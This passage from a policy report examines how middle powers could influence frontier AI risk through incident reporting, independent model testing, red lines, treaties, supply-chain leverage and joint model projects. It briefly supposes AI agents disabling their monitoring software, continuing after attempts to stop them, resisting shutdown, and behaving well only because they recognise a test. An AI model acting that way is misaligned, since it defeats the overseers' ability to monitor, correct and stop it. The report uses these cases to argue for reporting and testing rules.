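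Leicht goes further and argues that the attempt does harm. American opponents can portray AI safety as a European import. When campaigners say openly that they want foreign laws and treaties to constrain the United States, Washington becomes more likely to reject any treaty that might do so. At home, they ask governments to use scarce influence to secure a benefit for the whole world, and so governments stop listening to them on other AI questions. Leicht would rather they help middle powers defend themselves against misuse, avoid mass impoverishment if AI replaces workers, and stay out of wars that a sudden shift in power could provoke. European rearmament, for example, could pay for technology that protects against AI-enabled attacks.

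The prediction about enforcement has been only partly tested. The AI Office has been more active since August than Leicht's account would suggest, but so far it has mainly asked questions, which are a small burden for a developer to answer. An order to withdraw a profitable model would be a much better test of whether the EU can withstand American pressure.

Leicht's evidence for the backlash is a reading of American politics and includes no polls or votes. California and New York have passed frontier AI laws, so plenty of American legislators accept such rules. But a treaty depends more on the federal government, where Leicht's pessimism is easier to defend.

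The alternative also has a weakness. Better disease surveillance and well-maintained software would limit the damage from misuse, and a state can have both without anyone's permission, but they would do much less against a system that had escaped its developer's control. A middle power that followed Leicht's advice completely would be safer from terrorists and hackers but would still depend on American and Chinese decisions for protection from loss of control. Leicht leaves open the possibility that stronger middle powers might one day influence AI development again.

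### Gaps a state can close alone

Schwab and colleagues reply that middle powers have mostly made the change Leicht recommends. The great majority of their provisions apply to how people buy, deploy and use AI. Many of these provisions lack a part they need to work, which a government can add without waiting for a treaty.

Incident reporting is the clearest case. A duty to report needs a body that receives the report, an event that triggers it, a deadline, and a consequence for failing to report. Of the 27 reporting provisions in the mapping, 19 set no consequence. Only three combine a deadline with a consequence. Two are in EU law, and the third gives Brazilian courts 72 hours to report harm from generative AI.

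Several governments use reporting systems designed for fraud, cyberattacks or data breaches to collect reports of AI incidents. This saves time because the regulator already knows the companies, but the existing reporting criteria may not cover AI incidents. If an AI agent at a bank switched off the software that monitors it, but leaked no data and moved no money, the bank might not have to report it. Israel's money-laundering authority has adapted its criteria by telling firms to report suspicions that involve generative AI or deepfakes.

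Canada has a testing institute but no duty to report serious AI incidents. It could require banks, hospitals and power companies to tell the institute within 72 hours whenever an AI agent keeps working after someone tries to stop it, and fine those that don't. The law would not need developers' agreement, but it would cover only organisations that use AI, and only incidents they notice. A similar Australian law would have shortened the three-month wait for news of the Medicare breach only if the portal's own staff had spotted the intruder. To avoid depending on them, Australia would need to require OpenAI itself to report, perhaps as a condition of selling to the government.

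The two sides partly agree on government contracts. Leicht distinguishes conditions that favour domestic suppliers, which he regards as a step towards harmful protectionism, from conditions that require suppliers to provide evidence about their systems. Schwab and colleagues found only the second kind in their sample, for instance in Japan's procurement guideline.

Somebody also has to combine the reports. Each duty in the mapping requires one organisation to report on what it controls, and no public body is responsible for noticing when the same fault appears in five countries or three models. Schwab and colleagues, following Iradukunda, suggest that a state could record its incidents under the harm categories in the EU's Code and share them with the AI Office. A Kenyan regulator that couldn't fine an American developer could then give evidence to a regulator that can. However, the better-resourced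 partner would tend to set the agenda and the methods.

Rules that lack a means of verification can sometimes be fixed with a small addition. Dubai's financial free zone attached conditions to some commercial uses of autonomous systems in 2023, and later created the certification scheme those conditions needed.

### Testing by permission

Independent evaluators can look for dangers a developer missed or had reason to play down. Ideally, the developer gives them access before release, and they try to make the model do something dangerous and compare the result with a limit set in advance. They then report to the developer and to any government that can act. A team in a third country has no stake in the company's sales and may have less stake in the rivalry between the United States and China. It can repeat another institute's tests and run new ones in languages the developer neglected.

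Testing before release currently depends almost entirely on the developer's consent. METR and Apollo Research, two independent testing organisations, examine unreleased models under voluntary arrangements. According to research cited by Schwab and colleagues, evaluators say that access is inconsistent and that they get days, not weeks, to test. Apollo Research has also called for deeper "white-box" access in tests for loss of control, so that testers can examine a model's inner workings as well as its answers. A tester who sees only the answers may not be able to tell a safe model from one that behaves well because it has recognised the test.

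Testers depend less on a developer's consent after a model is released. If the developer has published the model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), anyone can download it and test it for as long as they like. Testers can use a closed model as ordinary customers, though its safeguards may hide what it could do without them. But after release the public has the model too, and nobody can recall weights that thousands of people have copied.

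The EU can reduce this dependence because the AI Office has the power to evaluate models itself. The Office has hired METR to help with methods for assessing loss of control, one of five areas of systemic risk on which it sought outside help. A specialist laboratory in Estonia or Denmark could be hired in the same way and work under EU authority that its own government lacks.

Other states could attach consequences to what their institutes find. Schwab and colleagues see this as a matter of changing the institutes' mandates, since most already have some technical capacity. A parliament could forbid public bodies from buying any model that its institute had found to resist shutdown. The ban would need to cover untested models too, because otherwise a developer with something to hide could avoid it by refusing the test. Japan or Britain might win cooperation this way, but New Zealand might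 just lose access to the product.

### The call for red lines

The organisers of the Global Call for AI Red Lines, a campaign for international prohibitions that The Future Society helps to lead, report agreement in their workshops on six areas: mass manipulation, children's safety, loss of control, CBRN uplift, offensive cyber capability and lethal autonomous weapons. Under the proposal, a developer would have to show before release that its model lacked a forbidden capability. Independent evaluators would check this, and an international body would have the power to audit and certify the result.

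Middle powers could sponsor such an agreement and put its limits into their own law first, though existing bans give them little to build on. Schwab and colleagues calculate that 43% of the prohibitions they mapped fall within the six areas, but hardly any of those concern CBRN uplift or offensive cyber capability. Countries also write their bans differently. Peru, Chile and Singapore use only outright prohibitions, while others permit an activity under certain conditions, so a treaty drafted in one style would be awkward to apply in countries that use the other.

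An expert workshop in February 2026 concluded that enforceable red lines need agreed thresholds, ways to verify compliance, and a diplomatic coalition. Thresholds are hard to set even for a seemingly clear rule like "No AI may help anyone make a biological weapon," because a model that explains ordinary virology helps a little. Negotiators would have to decide how large an improvement in a novice's results, and on which laboratory task, crosses the line.

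Leicht sees no way that an American government would let other countries dictate its AI policy, and suspects that most powerful decision-makers have never heard of the campaign. Supporters hope the text will be useful once the public is alarmed enough to demand action. Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) similarly suggests that rapid progress may become politically possible only in a crisis. To prepare for one, Chatham House recommends diplomatic back-channels and networks of experts, modelled on Cold War hotlines and existing cybersecurity arrangements. It also wants developers to share more with governments, since private companies hold most of the data on what AI can do and how it fails.

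These preparations are fairly cheap, and a country with a competent institute could start now. They suit a severe cyberattack, from which governments could recover and learn. Waiting for a crisis is a much worse plan for loss of control, because the first serious failure might be irreversible.

### Other states in a treaty led by the US and China

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, November 2025) contains a draft treaty written at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit. The treaty aims to halt progress towards superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people at every mental task, until researchers know how to build it safely. The halt could last decades, but people could keep using existing AI.

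The treaty has to be nearly global. If the United States paused alone, Scher and colleagues estimate that a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused without binding anyone else, the next competitor might take a couple of years to catch up. Other states would have little say at first because the United States and China would be the only initial members of the Executive Council that governs the agreement. The council could later admit states with significant power or particular leverage over AI development. Scher and colleagues expect most governments to join once they understand the danger. The coalition could also offer security and access to AI infrastructure to states that join, and impose sanctions on those that refuse.

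The treaty's limits would apply to developers far below today's frontier. It would ban any training run above 10^24 operations, a tenth of the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk and a hundredth of California's threshold. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, a powerful type of AI chip, outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so a Swiss university with a $1 million cluster would have to let inspectors in. Because better algorithms could make small runs dangerous, the treaty would also restrict some research.

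France and Canada would probably give up more than Kenya, because they have companies that train large models and hope to train larger ones. A government that has promised its voters sovereign AI would find this hard to justify, especially without a seat on the council. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for such a treaty does not exist yet. In *Threading the Needle*, Leicht calls pausing AI "bad policy and worse politics".

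A government asked to accept such limits would want to know when they end. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) considers this question, assuming that NATO members and China have signed but some states with modest AI capacity have not. Finke examined agreements on nuclear and biological weapons, the climate and the ozone layer, and found none that specifies when the whole treaty should end because it has achieved its purpose. Their provisions on ending mainly cover what happens when one country wants to leave early.

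Finke argues that a good condition for raising the limits should, above all, track whether AI has become safe to develop. Respect for national sovereignty ranks next, then ease of verification, then precedent. The paper recommends a fixed period during which a new organisation works out when development can safely resume. Signatories could still withdraw in extraordinary circumstances, with four months' notice.

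The notice period is based on a scenario in which a country that hasn't signed the treaty acquires enough chips for a training run at the treaty's limit and begins building a data centre. The fastest construction so far took about four months, so a signatory that gave notice on the first day would be free to respond by the time the data centre was ready. A single determined non-signatory could therefore bring down the treaty, which gives the great powers a reason to offer such a country good terms.

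For most middle powers, the new organisation is a more promising source of influence. It would need scientists who can judge whether a safety method works, and Britain, Canada and Singapore have been training people in related skills. But Finke warns that governments may hesitate to join if a council of experts with its own view of which dangers matter most can decide when the limits rise.

### Neutral verification

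The United States and China would each want proof that the other was keeping to a treaty, but inspection could expose secrets. Scher and colleagues want inspectors to have continuing physical access to chips at first, and admit that this might leak sensitive information. For example, an American engineer inspecting a Chinese data centre might learn how the company there trains its models. *Middle powers in AI governance*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests that middle powers could offer "neutral ground" for diplomacy between the two countries; they might also supply the inspectors.

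The two powers would first agree on what to measure. A team from a third country would then count the chips, check whether they were running an existing model or training a new one, and report only whether the facility had kept to the rules. Better technology could reduce what the team needs to see. Schwab and colleagues cite work on hardware and cryptographic methods that would confirm how much computation a training run used without revealing the model's weights.

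Inspectors whom both sides trust would be hard to find. Britain and Canada have the expertise but share intelligence with the United States, so China would hardly consider them neutral. Singapore works with both powers, but its pool of specialists is small and would become an obvious target for spies. Under the draft treaty, the United States and China would also keep gathering their own evidence. A neutral team would probably be most useful when one side accuses the other of cheating and neither believes the other's experts.

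### Britain's G20 presidency

Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) argues that middle powers increasingly see that they need to work together on AI, and that Britain should help them. In December, Krasodomski's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) proposed that Britain use its G20 presidency to lead on global guardrails against loss of control, with the United States and China on board. Krasodomski also co-wrote the Chatham House paper that forecast rapid progress only in a crisis.

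The country that holds the G20 presidency shapes the agenda and chairs the talks on a joint declaration, which each government then carries out at home. The G20 suits this subject because its members include the two AI superpowers, along with India, Brazil, Japan, South Korea and the EU. A coalition of middle powers can agree on a safeguard, but only the United States and China have direct authority over the leading developers. Britain can also draw on its institute's experience of testing agents that exceeded their instructions.

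The G20 works by consensus, however, so either superpower could block any sentence it disliked, and its declarations aren't binding. The New Delhi summit showed how little a text may contain when everyone has to accept it. Singapore, Switzerland, Kenya and New Zealand aren't members and would depend on others to speak for them. A narrow request would have a better chance than a general statement on guardrails. Britain could ask members to warn one another promptly when an AI agent developed in their territory breaks into systems abroad. If such a commitment had been in place in June, Australia would have had grounds to expect a warning from Washington about the Medicare portal.

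## Supply chains, joint models and access as sources of influence

The United States and China can easily refuse a demand for guardrails from a country that has nothing they need. Several proposals would give non-frontier states more bargaining power by having them own part of the AI supply chain, build a frontier model together, or secure reliable access to American models. Supporters of these proposals mostly want to reduce dependence, meaning another government's power to cut a country off or set harsh terms. Frontier risk is a separate problem, because guaranteed access to a powerful model would protect a Dutch company from losing it overnight but wouldn't protect anyone from a terrorist who uses the same model to design a virus.

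### What the chip-making states control

The most advanced chips depend on the Dutch company ASML, the only producer of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which use light to print the finest circuit patterns onto silicon wafers. ASML makes about 70 of these machines a year, according to Dylan in *Challenges to Chokepoints*. The German companies Zeiss and Trumpf make mirrors and lasers for ASML's machines. Taiwan's TSMC, the world's largest contract chip manufacturer, makes chips for Nvidia. South Korea leads in high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI processors need, and Japan supplies materials and production equipment.

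If the Dutch government stopped ASML from delivering EUV machines and from sending engineers to maintain the installed ones, TSMC could not expand as planned, Nvidia would have fewer chips to sell, and American developers would eventually have less computing power than they wanted. These effects would take time to appear because existing machines and chips would keep working for a while. Replacing ASML would take much longer. One EUV light source has more than 450,000 components, and estimates of the technology's development cost run to tens of billions of dollars. Canon has worked for years on an alternative that stamps circuits onto wafers, but the stamps still wear out.

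The United States would probably retaliate long before it found a substitute. ASML makes EUV machines under an American licence, and its subsidiary in San Diego builds the light source. The US foreign direct product rule lets the Commerce Department control goods made abroad with American technology. Washington could also respond in unrelated fields, such as finance or military cooperation.

Dylan, who once led policy work at Britain's AI Security Institute, looked for evidence of Dutch leverage in a dispute from 2022 to 2024, when the United States pressed the Netherlands to stop ASML selling some of its older machines to China. The Dutch had a lot to lose, since China bought 70% of the machines of that type that ASML sold in 2024. They agreed to controls in January 2023 but introduced them only in June, and ASML kept shipping machines under new licences for months afterwards.

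Former officials told Dylan that the two governments had agreed the timetable in advance, which suggests that the delay was not a result of successful bargaining. Washington could have applied the foreign direct product rule from the start, but held back mainly because the Biden administration valued its alliances. None of the former American officials mentioned fear of Dutch retaliation. The case is an imperfect test, because the Netherlands never threatened to withhold machines from American companies or their suppliers. It does show that the possibility hardly worried the officials who would have had to deal with it, even under a president unusually considerate of allies.

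Dylan concludes that a middle power has real leverage only if the leading power can't easily replace what it supplies, would suffer more than the middle power from a cut-off, and couldn't break the middle power's resistance by escalating. The Netherlands clearly meets the first condition and probably fails the other two. Cambridge's Bennett School (2026) is more optimistic about positions like the Netherlands' and describes ASML's machines as a potential "weapon" that could cut any country off from advanced chips. It is right about the damage a cut-off could do, but it doesn't account for what the Dutch would suffer in return.

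A coalition of countries that demanded less might do better. Leicht (2026), in *The Moonshot*, suggests a "coercion shield", in which the coalition would restrict EUV machines, raw materials and perhaps memory chips only if Washington stopped Nvidia from selling chips to its members. Nvidia would then have a strong reason to lobby the American government on the coalition's behalf. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) advises against using supply chains to apply pressure at all, because that would invite the confrontation middle powers want to avoid.

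Small and middle powers could in theory use supply-chain leverage to make frontier models safer. The Dutch government, for example, could let ASML sell machines only if American developers allowed the EU's AI Office to test models before using them internally. But ASML sells to chipmakers, not to AI laboratories, so the demand would have to pass through several companies before it reached a developer, and Washington would probably treat it as hostile. Leicht would instead use the leverage to obtain chips, and Chatham House would use it to secure long-term access to models or computing power. Either deal would reduce dependence but would not make the models safer.

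### The case for a joint frontier model

*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025), whose 29 authors include Yoshua Bengio, proposes that middle powers build frontier models together. The paper argues that it makes sense to share the cost of training a model because that cost is the same however many countries use the result. The cost of running the model grows with the number of users, so each country can pay for its own use.

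No single middle power has nearly enough computing power. In October 2025 the United States had the equivalent of 1,079,000 H100 chips and China 231,000, while the other six members of the G7 had 79,000 between them. Talent looks more promising. Of the 100 most-cited machine learning researchers, 87 come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. However, those 87 include people who grew up in Canada or France and now work in California, and they might not join a project if invited.

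Abecassis and colleagues suggest a few central sites. Members would contribute money, data or computing power and receive rights to the models in return. They want appointed managers to make decisions quickly under government oversight. Their precedents include CERN, the European physics laboratory, and the aircraft maker Airbus.

Canada and Germany took a smaller step in February 2026 when they formed the Sovereign Technology Alliance to reduce their technology dependence. They could reduce it by sharing data centres or buying from each other's companies, without training a frontier model. The alliance could still become useful for safety if they used it to pool the staff of their testing bodies.

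### What it would cost

Leicht estimates that a serious attempt to reach the frontier would cost about $500 billion over four years.

| Item | Estimated cost |
|---|---|
| About 3 million chips and the data centres for them | $275–300 billion |
| Compensation and subsidies to keep voters on side | $80 billion |
| Staff | $65 billion |
| Rented computing power and converted supercomputers | $25 billion |
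| Buying existing AI companies | $25 billion |
| Energy and grid improvements | $13 billion |
| Access to American coding agents | $3 billion |

Leicht says the numbers could be well off but is fairly confident of the order of magnitude. They are far higher than the projections by Abecassis and colleagues, who expect a leading training run in 2028 to cost $6.6 billion and a leading computing cluster $20.6 billion. The estimates differ mainly because those projections cover one run and one cluster, while Leicht's also includes years of failed experiments, AI agents that help with the research, and salaries high enough to attract people from American laboratories. Anthropic pays xAI $1.25 billion a month to rent a single cluster, so the higher estimate is probably closer to what staying at the frontier requires.

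Leicht's project would cost about $125 billion a year. Brookings expects five American companies to spend more than $700 billion on capital investment in 2026, much of it for AI. The comparison exaggerates the gap, because those companies also need computing power to serve customers around the world. But existing public programmes are far smaller than either. In July the EU invited bids for up to seven AI "gigafactories", with up to €10 billion of public money and at least €20 billion from investors. Noetra, a Japanese project to develop models for robots and industry, plans a cluster of 27,500 chips, less than 1% of the number Leicht thinks a frontier project needs.

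American policy is an even greater obstacle than money. The project would need Nvidia's chips and, at first, American coding agents, and Washington could withhold both or tempt members away one at a time. Leicht thinks the EU, Canada and Australia are the most likely founders and doubts that Britain, Japan or South Korea would reliably join. Leicht told Reed in an interview that every six months of delay would add about $100 billion to the cost and that the project probably won't happen. In a reply in *The Future's Not Set*, guywj praises the essay but warns that it could become an argument for doing nothing.

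### Would another developer make AI safer?

The safety objection to a joint model is that it would give American and Chinese developers another rival in a race that is already too fast, and give spies another set of model weights to steal. A latecomer also has strong reasons to hurry because, according to *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development*, the leader's advantage can only grow once AI automates most AI research. A coalition that believed this would be tempted to cut testing to catch up before then.

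Abecassis and colleagues reply that a public partnership need not pursue quick profits or market share, so it could concentrate on making models trustworthy. They treat responsible development as both an aim and a way to recruit researchers who dislike how private laboratories work. If enough good researchers left for that reason, other developers might have to improve their practices to keep staff.

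This reply would be stronger if the blueprint specified what tests a model must pass before release, or what discovery would make the partnership stop training. The blueprint lets members decide whether to license their models or release them openly. Open release would make the safety problem much worse if the project came close to the frontier. In the full 80,000 Hours interview transcript, Leicht expects Americans to object that "every terrorist, every non-state actor, every rogue nation" would get the model.

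Leicht's own plan shows how hard it would be to build a frontier model differently from today's leading developers. The project would copy their structure, because no other has produced a frontier model, and hire their researchers, partly for the techniques they bring. It would try to deploy a frontier model about two years after launch. That schedule would leave a partnership little time to try a safer approach, but if it spent years on one, it might never reach the frontier.

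The best safety argument for the project is that the coalition's governments would have direct legal authority, which middle powers now lack, over a frontier developer. They could order it to pause or to admit inspectors. But they would also have invested hundreds of billions of dollars in its success, so they might not want to use that authority.

Leicht considers a project that falls short of the frontier useless as protection against an American cut-off. Such a project could still be worthwhile for addressing frontier risk, because it would train hundreds of people who understand how advanced models work and could then test other companies' models. A government that mainly wanted those people could get them much more cheaply by expanding its safety institute.

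### Adopting AI instead of building it

*The Race Worth Winning* (Leicht and Ball, 2026) argues that middle powers should put most of their effort into using frontier AI well in government and the economy. These countries don't control whether or how developers build it, but they have working institutions and industries that it could improve. The summary published by the Foundation for American Innovation raises four practical problems: how to guarantee access, how to reform the public sector, which bottlenecks in the AI economy a country could occupy, and how to support citizens if income moves from wages to capital and from their country to the places that build AI.

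Leicht and Ball's advice is mainly a plan for prosperity, and it could raise or lower frontier risk. An electricity company that uses a frontier model to find flaws in its software is harder to attack. But if it also lets AI agents run its substations, it creates a new way for a loss of control to hurt people. A government that followed the advice would therefore need to decide where agents may act without approval, and to practise running essential services without them.

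Some critics think this approach deepens the dependence it is meant to manage. In a later version of Leicht's argument, European industry would work closely with American laboratories. The economist Cristina Caffarra (2026) calls this a recipe for further capture in *"Middle Power Leverage" is Vassalage with Better Branding*. The worry is reasonable, since a factory that has fed its production data into one company's model will find it hard to switch to another. But a country that avoids frontier AI may lose markets. *Against Comparative Advantage* warns that foreign firms with better models could overtake established companies, especially in industries where the winner takes most of the market.

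Hosting data centres gives some countries a way to bargain for access to AI models. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) modelled what makes a country attractive to investors and found that a fast connection to electricity matters more than energy prices or tax breaks. A one-year delay in connection would cost an illustrative 100-megawatt American data centre more than $500 million over its lifetime. A country that can connect a site quickly could ask for guaranteed use of the models running there. It could also ask for the right to inspect the site and cut its power in an emergency. That would be one of the few bargains in this field that helps with loss of control, although the same model might also be running in other countries.

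### Chatham House's four approaches

Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) treats full independence as unrealistic and offers four ways for a state to gain more control over the AI it uses. These approaches were not designed to address frontier risk, so the last column below gives this report's assessment of how each one affects it.

| Approach | Example | Main cost | Effect on frontier risk |
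|---|---|---|---|
| Specialise in one part of the supply chain | The Netherlands, Taiwan | Large investment in a niche that may lose its value | None, unless the state uses its leverage to demand safety measures |
| Align with one superpower | United Arab Emirates | Little room to manoeuvre if that power changes its priorities | Small, though an agreement could include warnings about dangerous models |
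| Share resources with other states | EU | Difficult coordination, especially in large groups | Moderate, if members also share testing and rules |
| Hedge by using several suppliers | Japan, Singapore | High technical demands and suspicion from every supplier | Small, and there are more models to test |

The approaches can overlap. The Netherlands, for example, specialises through ASML and shares through the EU. The UAE bargained from a strong position, offering capital and energy in return for advanced models and a large data centre. Even so, Chatham House calls alignment a bet that the superpower will remain willing and able to provide access. It advises aligned states to keep enough technical staff at home to monitor and evaluate foreign systems, so that they can leave a bad arrangement, but the same staff could also check whether a model resists shutdown.

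Chatham House also considers Google's 2014 purchase of DeepMind, for over $500 million, a major strategic loss for Britain. The sale mattered for frontier risk too, because it gave a California company the final say over DeepMind's models.

### Can these states act together?

Brookings makes the fullest case for collective action to reduce dependence. It argues that Europe, Japan and South Korea should leave building the best general-purpose model to others and cooperate on AI for critical services such as hospitals, railways, ports and power grids. Buyers in these sectors may care more about security and legal control than price, which gives trusted suppliers a chance against cheaper Chinese ones. The cooperating countries would pool what requires scale, such as large training runs and computing power, and keep control of how they use the results.

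Public purchasing would supply much of the money. EU authorities buy about €2 trillion of goods and services a year, 200 times the public funding offered for the gigafactories. If European, Japanese and South Korean governments committed part of that spending in advance and opened their tenders to one another's companies, suppliers could borrow against guaranteed orders. Airbus grew partly through such orders. Gaia-X, a European plan for shared cloud infrastructure, had many members, but no one was responsible for delivering a product, and it never produced a competitor to the large American cloud companies.

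The same contracts could lower some frontier risk. A railway could refuse to buy a control system unless the supplier showed that staff could switch it off and run trains by hand. That would limit the damage from a misbehaving system but would not affect what developers train or test in their laboratories.

Joint purchasing would also test how much independence Washington allows. Japan, South Korea and the EU belong to Pax Silica, an American-led initiative on AI supply chains. A draft State Department letter, reported by Reuters in August, would bar members from joining "duplicative initiatives" whose expectations conflict with American ones. A middle-power coalition could easily fit that description, though nobody outside the department knew whether officials would send the letter.

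The columnist Gideon Rachman is sceptical of middle-power cooperation in *The trouble with the middle powers project* (The Straits Times, 2026), published in November after the American, Chinese and Russian presidents met in Shenzhen. He thinks smaller nations are already dangerously dependent and expects American and Chinese dominance of AI to make their position worse. Brookings also sees them as dependent, but treats this as the reason to cooperate. They disagree partly about timing. If countries need American chips, weapons and models before they can build alternatives, Washington can stop a coalition while it is still weak.

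Other sceptics doubt that the members would trust one another. A commentary from the Lowy Institute observes that calling many different countries "middle powers" makes joint action seem more plausible than it is, because cooperation requires each to accept limits on its freedom. Les Rencontres Économiques' *Power in the Twenty-First Century* cites BRICS as an example of ambition without cohesion. These objections are strongest against a $500 billion project that no member can easily leave, weaker against three governments agreeing to open a few tenders, and weakest against safety institutes sharing test results, which some already do.

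### Choosing before the future is clear

The value of each strategy depends on how AI develops. *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Winter-Levy et al., 2026), a Carnegie paper, builds four scenarios from the speed of progress at the frontier and the "frontier premium", which is the gap between the best systems and open or otherwise cheap alternatives.

The "Chokepoint World" scenario combines fast progress with a large gap. In it, developers learn to stop rivals from copying their models, the United States keeps its lead in chips, and national security agencies restrict the most powerful systems. The names of the other scenarios, "Tiered Access", "Transform or Die" and "Adopt for Advantage", fit the three remaining combinations. The general verdict in the table that supply-chain positions are valuable comes from Winter-Levy, and the rest follows from applying the two variables, the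 speed of progress and the size of the gap.

| Scenario | Progress and gap | Supply-chain position | Joint frontier model | Adoption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chokepoint World | Fast, large | Most valuable | Most useful, but hardest to build | Depends on American permission |
| Tiered Access | Slow, large | Helps to secure a better tier | Useful, with more time to build | Limited by the tier |
| Transform or Die | Fast, small | Still a source of income | Hard to justify | Urgent |
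| Adopt for Advantage | Slow, small | Still a source of income | Probably a waste | Best return |

Winter-Levy finds that leverage at supply-chain chokepoints is valuable in almost every scenario, and most valuable where AI poses the greatest threat to middle powers' economic and political standing. But Dylan's evidence from the Netherlands suggests that a strong position may bring in money without changing American decisions. Adoption helps in all four scenarios, though a foreign government limits the benefit in two of them. A joint frontier model is a good investment only if the gap stays large.

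A small gap between the best model and its alternatives helps a country stay independent, because if it loses access to the best model, it can use one nearly as capable. But this also makes some frontier risks, such as weapons uplift and cyberattacks, harder to contain, because criminals and terrorists can use that model too. With a large gap, fewer people have dangerous capabilities, but loss of control could begin inside a secretive American laboratory where no outside government would see the warning signs.

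A public team that can test advanced models would therefore be useful in every scenario. If the gap is small, the team can download a near-frontier model and warn hospitals and software companies about its capabilities. In Chokepoint World, the team would need the developer's permission, which a supply-chain position might help it get. South Korea, for example, could ask for early access for its safety institute as part of a long-term agreement to supply memory chips. That is a much smaller request than asking the United States to slow down, and American companies would gain very little by refusing it.
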